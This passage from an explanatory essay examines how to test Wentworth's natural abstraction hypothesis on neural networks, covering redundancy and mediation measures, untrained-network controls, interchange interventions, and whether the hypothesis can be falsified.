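Nanda and colleagues compared blocks with each other but did not test whether two blocks are independent given the class. They used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is close to 1 when two sets of activations arrange the same pictures in nearly the same way. In a ResNet50 with adversarial training, two random blocks, each containing a tenth of the layer's units, had a CKA of about 0.8. In an ordinary ResNet50, each block had to contain about a fifth of the layer to reach a similar value. Some of this similarity may come from units that belong to both blocks.

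A high CKA does not refute mediation, because the class alone could produce it. If the activations for cats are far from those for lorries in every block, the blocks arrange the pictures similarly. To test whether the blocks share anything else, a researcher could subtract the average activations of each class and compare two separate blocks again. Any correlation that remained on new pictures would be evidence against mediation.

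The mediation error can easily exceed the information that the class can account for. Suppose that, given the class, the two blocks still share ten independent directions of variation, such as brightness or the angle of the object, with a correlation of 0.9 along each. If the distributions are normal, each direction adds 1.2 bits, so the mediation error is 12 bits, while ten classes can account for at most 3.32 bits.

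Researchers have found that long training can push the last hidden layer towards *neural collapse*, where all pictures of one training class produce the same activations. If the collapse were complete, nothing would vary within a class, so any two blocks of the layer would be independent given the class. Each block would also determine the class, as long as no two classes produced the same activations in that block. The training label would then pass both tests and be an exact natural latent over the blocks.

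Such a result would be real but not very informative, because the network was trained to separate those classes. It would also hold better for the training pictures than for new ones. The flower results suggest that these layers do not usually collapse completely on other photographs, since a probe can use them to distinguish kinds of flower that the network was never trained to separate.

### What makes the units redundant

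Redundancy appears to depend on layer width. When Nanda and colleagues reduced ResNet50's last hidden layer to eight units, probes needed about 90% of them. Training on a larger set of photographs increased redundancy. Training methods designed to spread information through a layer, or to stop its units from repeating each other, made surprisingly little difference. Dropout had almost no effect at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8, whereas *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning* reported that it increased redundancy in small networks. The two studies used different measures and networks, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

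Duplicate neurons may explain the effect of width. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons. A random block would then usually contain a member of every large group. This would be one of the automatic passes that a test has to exclude.

Duplicate units probably don't fully explain the redundancy. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network with an added penalty on correlations between units, which should discourage copies, and its redundancy hardly changed. Information can be recoverable from many different blocks even if no two units are alike. For example, if each unit records a different random mixture of ten underlying quantities, almost any ten units are enough to recover all of them.

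### Removing features and counting bits

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) looked for redundancy in a large network for data on individual cells. The experimenters switched off internal features related to the same biological pathway, alone and in groups, and measured how much later features changed. For pairs, the combined effect was on average 74% of the sum of the separate effects. For groups of three, it was 59%. Out of 5000 measured effects of switching off three features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and 0.14% were larger.

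When removing two features together has a smaller effect than the sum of removing each alone, the paper interprets this as redundancy, but redundancy means something different in the natural latent condition. If either feature is enough to activate a later one, removing one changes nothing and removing both has a large effect, so the combined effect is larger than the sum. If the later feature needs both, removing either one switches it off, so the combined effect is half the sum. Two features can therefore carry entirely different information and still have a combined effect smaller than the sum. Testing the natural latent condition would require choosing a latent and measuring how well each feature predicts it.

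*Shannon observables* (2025) comes closer, because it measures information directly. It examines a convolutional *autoencoder*, a network whose encoder compresses a picture into a narrow layer, the *bottleneck*, and whose decoder rebuilds the picture from that layer. The analysis treats each activation in a layer as a separate source of information about the input. After the first pass through the training data, decoder layers were more redundant than encoder layers of the same size. One likely reason is that everything in the decoder has come through the bottleneck, so a large decoder layer has relatively little information to spread over its units.

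The same analysis measures *vulnerability*, which concerns the information permanently lost when one neuron is removed. A wider bottleneck had more redundancy and less vulnerability. According to the paper, a network can become less accurate even if removing a neuron loses no information, because its fixed weights may not be able to use the remaining copies. Experiments that switch off units and measure accuracy without retraining can therefore underestimate redundancy.

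If no neuron in a layer is vulnerable, then after removing any one neuron, the rest still give as much information about the input as the whole layer does. This is the stochastic form of weak redundancy, with the input picture as the latent. The picture also satisfies mediation automatically, as the previous layer does. A researcher could repeat the calculation after replacing the picture with a smaller variable, such as the colour of a bicycle. Weak redundancy and mediation would then both be real tests of what the layer encodes, but she would have to measure mediation separately.

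## What a passed test would show about a network

Suppose a researcher has excluded the automatic passes, tested the bicycle number on new photographs, and found that both errors are close to zero. She would like to conclude that the network uses the concept of colour, and that people and other networks share it. That conclusion needs four more claims:

- The network acquired the variable through training.
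- The network's output depends on the variable.
- Of all the natural latents in the data, this is one that other minds learn.
- Those minds hold it in a form that someone could match to the activation.

The two errors do not establish any of these claims.

### The untrained-network control

Entropy and mutual information do not change when we recode a variable reversibly. If a layer gives a different vector for every photograph, it is a reversible recoding of the photographs, so every natural latent over the patches is also a function of that layer's activations. A layer can have this property without training. For example, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models keep prompts distinct already holds for random initial weights. If the data contain a natural latent, a flexible enough search will therefore find it in an untrained network.

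Sometimes a single random unit is enough to distinguish two kinds of input. Suppose each photograph has 10,000 pixels, and half of the photographs show day and half show night. Every pixel has a brightness of +1 by day and −1 by night, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An untrained unit multiplies each pixel's brightness by a random weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Typically, one sign outnumbers the other by about 100 among the weights. The activation is then around 100 for one kind of photograph and −100 for the other, with a standard deviation of 50, so its sign distinguishes day from night 98% of the time.

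With this sign as the latent and the two halves of the photograph as the observables, each half leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the sign, and the mediation error is about 0.2 bits. The total error is 0.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a constant latent. The unit has learned nothing, but the difference between day and night is so redundant in these photographs that most random sums of pixels reveal it.

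A similar problem has appeared in interpretability research. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations using only a few active units from a large set, and researchers hope that each unit corresponds to a concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A separate language model wrote a description of each unit from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which tokens activate the unit.

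In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained network overlapped with the scores for versions with random weights. The test could fail, because scores fell almost to chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. In the smallest models, random weights gave noticeably lower scores. Trained and random models also differed in their later layers, where units in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while units in the random ones tended to respond to only one or a few.

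The same control applies to natural latent errors, although these scores measure something different. The researcher should repeat her whole procedure on several networks with the same architecture but random weights, including the search for a candidate, because the best of 512 activations may be good by luck. She can make the comparison stricter by drawing the random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that this gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's actual initial weights did.

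If the untrained networks do equally well, the colour is still a natural latent over the patches, and the translation theorem still applies to it. But the result is then evidence only about the photographs, not about what the network learned.

### Information that the network does not use

If a network's task is to separate racing bicycles from touring bicycles, its activations may carry a bicycle's colour because the pixels do, even if the colour has no effect on the output. A probe cannot show whether the colour has an effect, so the researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

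One way to do this is an *interchange intervention*. For example, she runs a captioning network on a picture of a red racing bicycle and then on a picture of a blue touring bicycle. She copies the bicycle number from the second run into the first and lets it continue. If the network uses this number to represent colour and nothing else, the caption should change from "red racing bicycle" to "blue racing bicycle".

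A concept may not correspond to one activation, so researchers often train a map that finds it in the layer. If the map is too powerful, the intervention becomes meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied experiments that compare a network with a simple algorithm. One such algorithm checks whether *a* equals *b* and whether *c* equals *d*, then checks whether the two answers agree. A reversible map converts the layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent one step of the algorithm. The experimenter swaps those coordinates between two runs, maps the result back into activations, and checks whether the network's output is what the algorithm would give.

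Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that the layer's activations differ for different inputs and that each possible output results from some setting of those activations. Roughly, the map can then recover the input, carry out the algorithm's step itself, and produce activations that lead to the required output.

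They also showed this in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Language models with random weights cannot do this, but with a nonlinear map they matched the algorithm on 100% of interventions. The smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task either, also matched the algorithm. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough.

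A powerful probe creates the same problem for redundancy, because it may compute the colour from a layer that only preserves the pixels. But linear maps can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. The researcher can at least fix the family of maps in advance and use it on both trained and untrained networks. A large difference between their results would be evidence of learning, even if a more powerful map would remove the difference.

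For a model that predicts one part of the data from another, the natural latent conditions provide some information about use. Suppose X1 is the first half of an article, X2 is the second half, and Λ is an exact natural latent over them. Since X1 determines Λ, and X1 and X2 are independent given Λ,

P[X2|X1] = P[X2|Λ]

If a language model predicts X2 perfectly from X1, its predictions depend on X1 only through Λ. They also differ between any two values of Λ, because X2 determines Λ. The model's behaviour must therefore depend on the information in Λ, although the activation the researcher found may be a redundant copy with no effect on the output. This argument does not apply to an image classifier, because it does not predict one half of a photograph from the other.

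### Which latents a network will learn

Wentworth and Lorell treat the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. Robert Adragna, who studied the assumptions behind the natural abstraction hypothesis as a fellow with the research group Dovetail, points out that every subset of the dogs could have a latent of its own. Three-legged grey dogs, for example, share the general properties of dogs plus facts about their own group, such as how a three-legged dog runs. No system could learn all of these latents, so we need a way to predict which ones a given system will learn.

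A set of thirty dogs has more than a billion subsets. In most of them, the dogs share nothing beyond what all dogs share. But if we describe dogs by 20 yes-or-no traits, and each trait can be required, excluded or ignored, we can still define about 3.5 billion groups.

This is consistent with the theorem that exact natural latents over the same observables carry the same information, because each group of dogs is a different set of observables. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between the groups.

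The training loss may partly determine which latents a network learns. Suppose one photograph in 20 shows a dog, and knowing the general properties of dogs saves an image model 100 bits on each of those photographs. That averages 5 bits per photograph over the whole dataset. If one photograph in ten million shows a grey dog with three legs, and knowing about that group saves another 10 bits, the average saving is only a millionth of a bit. Training would put almost no pressure on the model to learn the narrower latent. But the savings could rank differently for a model trained on a vet's records, and a concept that would save many bits may be too hard for a given architecture to learn. The mediation and redundancy errors contain no information about how many bits a latent would save or how hard it would be to learn.

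Wentworth gives a partial answer, claiming that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none is arbitrarily close to another. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who have the concept will not have slightly different versions of it. On this view, a mind need not use every natural abstraction, but which ones it uses is unambiguous.

If he is right, a researcher who has identified a network's concept only roughly has still identified it. But his claim is about the world and does not follow from the two conditions. In the coin example, keeping three binary digits of the bias was almost as good as keeping four, so different versions of a latent can be almost equally good.

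### Sharing information and sharing a concept

If two agents satisfy the assumptions of the translation theorem, one agent's latent determines the other's, but computing one from the other may be impractical. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth noted that a system can behave optimally even if it encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out. Its internal activations would look like noise, but they would pass an information test as easily as unencrypted ones, because encryption with a fixed key is reversible.

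Wentworth therefore expects minds to converge because training favours solutions that still work when the weights or the data change a little, not because of optimal behaviour alone. This is a plausible but separate claim. Testing it requires at least two trained networks and a measurement of how simple a map between their activations can be.

She would also need evidence about people. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 proposal suggested adapting a 2011 brain-imaging experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues. The researchers recorded the brain activity of people reading words for tools and dwellings or looking at drawings of them. They trained a classifier on the word recordings of all but one participant, then tested it on the remaining participant's drawing recordings. It could reliably tell tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12 participants tested this way. The reader proposed looking for a similar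 correspondence between a person's brain activity and an AI system's activations.

The same reader doubted that concepts are independent of the task. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may not exist. The anthropologists' own concepts came from maps drawn from above, and the navigators found those concepts equally hard to understand.

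Another reader separated two hypotheses. The *useful abstraction hypothesis* is that short summaries are enough for many predictions. The *unique abstraction hypothesis* is that there is only one natural set of these summaries. The reader accepted the first and rejected the second, partly because science has competing schools. Both kinds of navigation work, which supports this distinction. The translation theorem assumes that both agents have the same observables. Navigators who rely on different observations may not share the same observables, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they show how strong its assumption is.

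### What a failed test could mean

A failure is also hard to interpret. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* by Wentworth and Lorell imagined dividing an animal into tiny cubes and recording the atoms in each. Unless a cube contains DNA, it reveals almost nothing about whether the animal is a dog or a cat, though all the cubes together are enough to tell. "Dog" therefore fails the redundancy condition when the variables are cubes, but it may still pass when they are individual dogs.

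The theory could be wrong, the researcher could have chosen the wrong observables, or the estimator could be too weak. She can check the estimator by adding a known dependence to the data, as with the faint matching marks, but she has no such check for the observables. There are more than 10^152 ways to divide a layer of 512 units into two equal blocks, so she could always try another.

Wentworth (2023), in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, describes a related mistake, in which someone models a network as a decision tree, finds that the tree has to be enormous, and concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated. He blames the choice of a tree, and thinks that choosing single neurons or directions as the units of meaning can be the same mistake. The warning is reasonable, but one could use the same argument to excuse any failed test.

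He has changed his mind about a definition after a test on real data. His earlier method looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in a physical system, as a step towards finding an agent's goals. When he tried it on equations that describe how *E. coli* move in response to chemicals, the problem was extremely unstable numerically, and he concluded that his definition had left out important constraints. He took the result as evidence against that definition, not against the idea that such systems contain this kind of structure.

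### The dispute over falsifiability

Critics think the theory has had too little contact with examples or data. One reader of *The Plan 2025 Update* thought the theory rested on too few examples, likened it to the Aristotelian science that Francis Bacon attacked, and wanted close study of many particular words and concepts first. Another compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Nearly two years after Wentworth announced his plan, the researchers who formalised his early theorems had also worried that nobody had run a major test.

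Wentworth replies that physical systems also provide feedback. For example, he and Lorell ask how their mathematics applies to a rigid object when a simulation represents it as connected particles, as lit cells in a fixed grid, or as a mesh that changes over time. They have also written small tests using a model of a magnet and the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. Wentworth thinks researchers without good theory usually measure something other than what they intended.

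This is useful feedback, because a definition is bad if it no longer picks out the object when the representation changes. But it concerns whether physical systems contain natural latents. Under the hypothesis, many kinds of mind also learn them, and no simulation of a magnet can test that. Wentworth's other reply, that findings on today's networks may not apply to later ones, weakens the evidence from a passed test as much as from a failed one.

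The hypothesis about minds could fail a test, though no experiment could refute the theorems. A fair test would start with pictures containing variables that people recognise, and measurements on the pictures would confirm that these variables come close to meeting the natural latent conditions. The researchers would choose the observables, the maps and the pass marks in advance, then train several architectures until they predicted the pictures well.

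There would be strong evidence against convergence if, for most of these variables, simple maps worked no better on trained networks than on untrained ones and interventions did not have the expected effects. The networks would then hold the information only in forms that other minds could not easily use. If people could not recognise most of the variables that the networks did share, the link to human concepts would be in doubt.

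Wentworth calls the hypothesis an empirical claim, so he should accept such evidence in principle. But he told AXRP that the hypothesis could hold even if some human concepts don't match the natural boundaries, and that his framework does not yet cover mathematical concepts such as a group. A few failures would therefore not refute it, and he has not said how many would. He could also reply that later networks will be different.

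People who already expect concepts to depend on a mind's architecture would probably accept a failure readily, but a passed test on simple pictures would be unlikely to persuade critics who object to toy cases. Both sides would have to agree on the concepts, the observables and an acceptable failure rate before anyone trained the networks.
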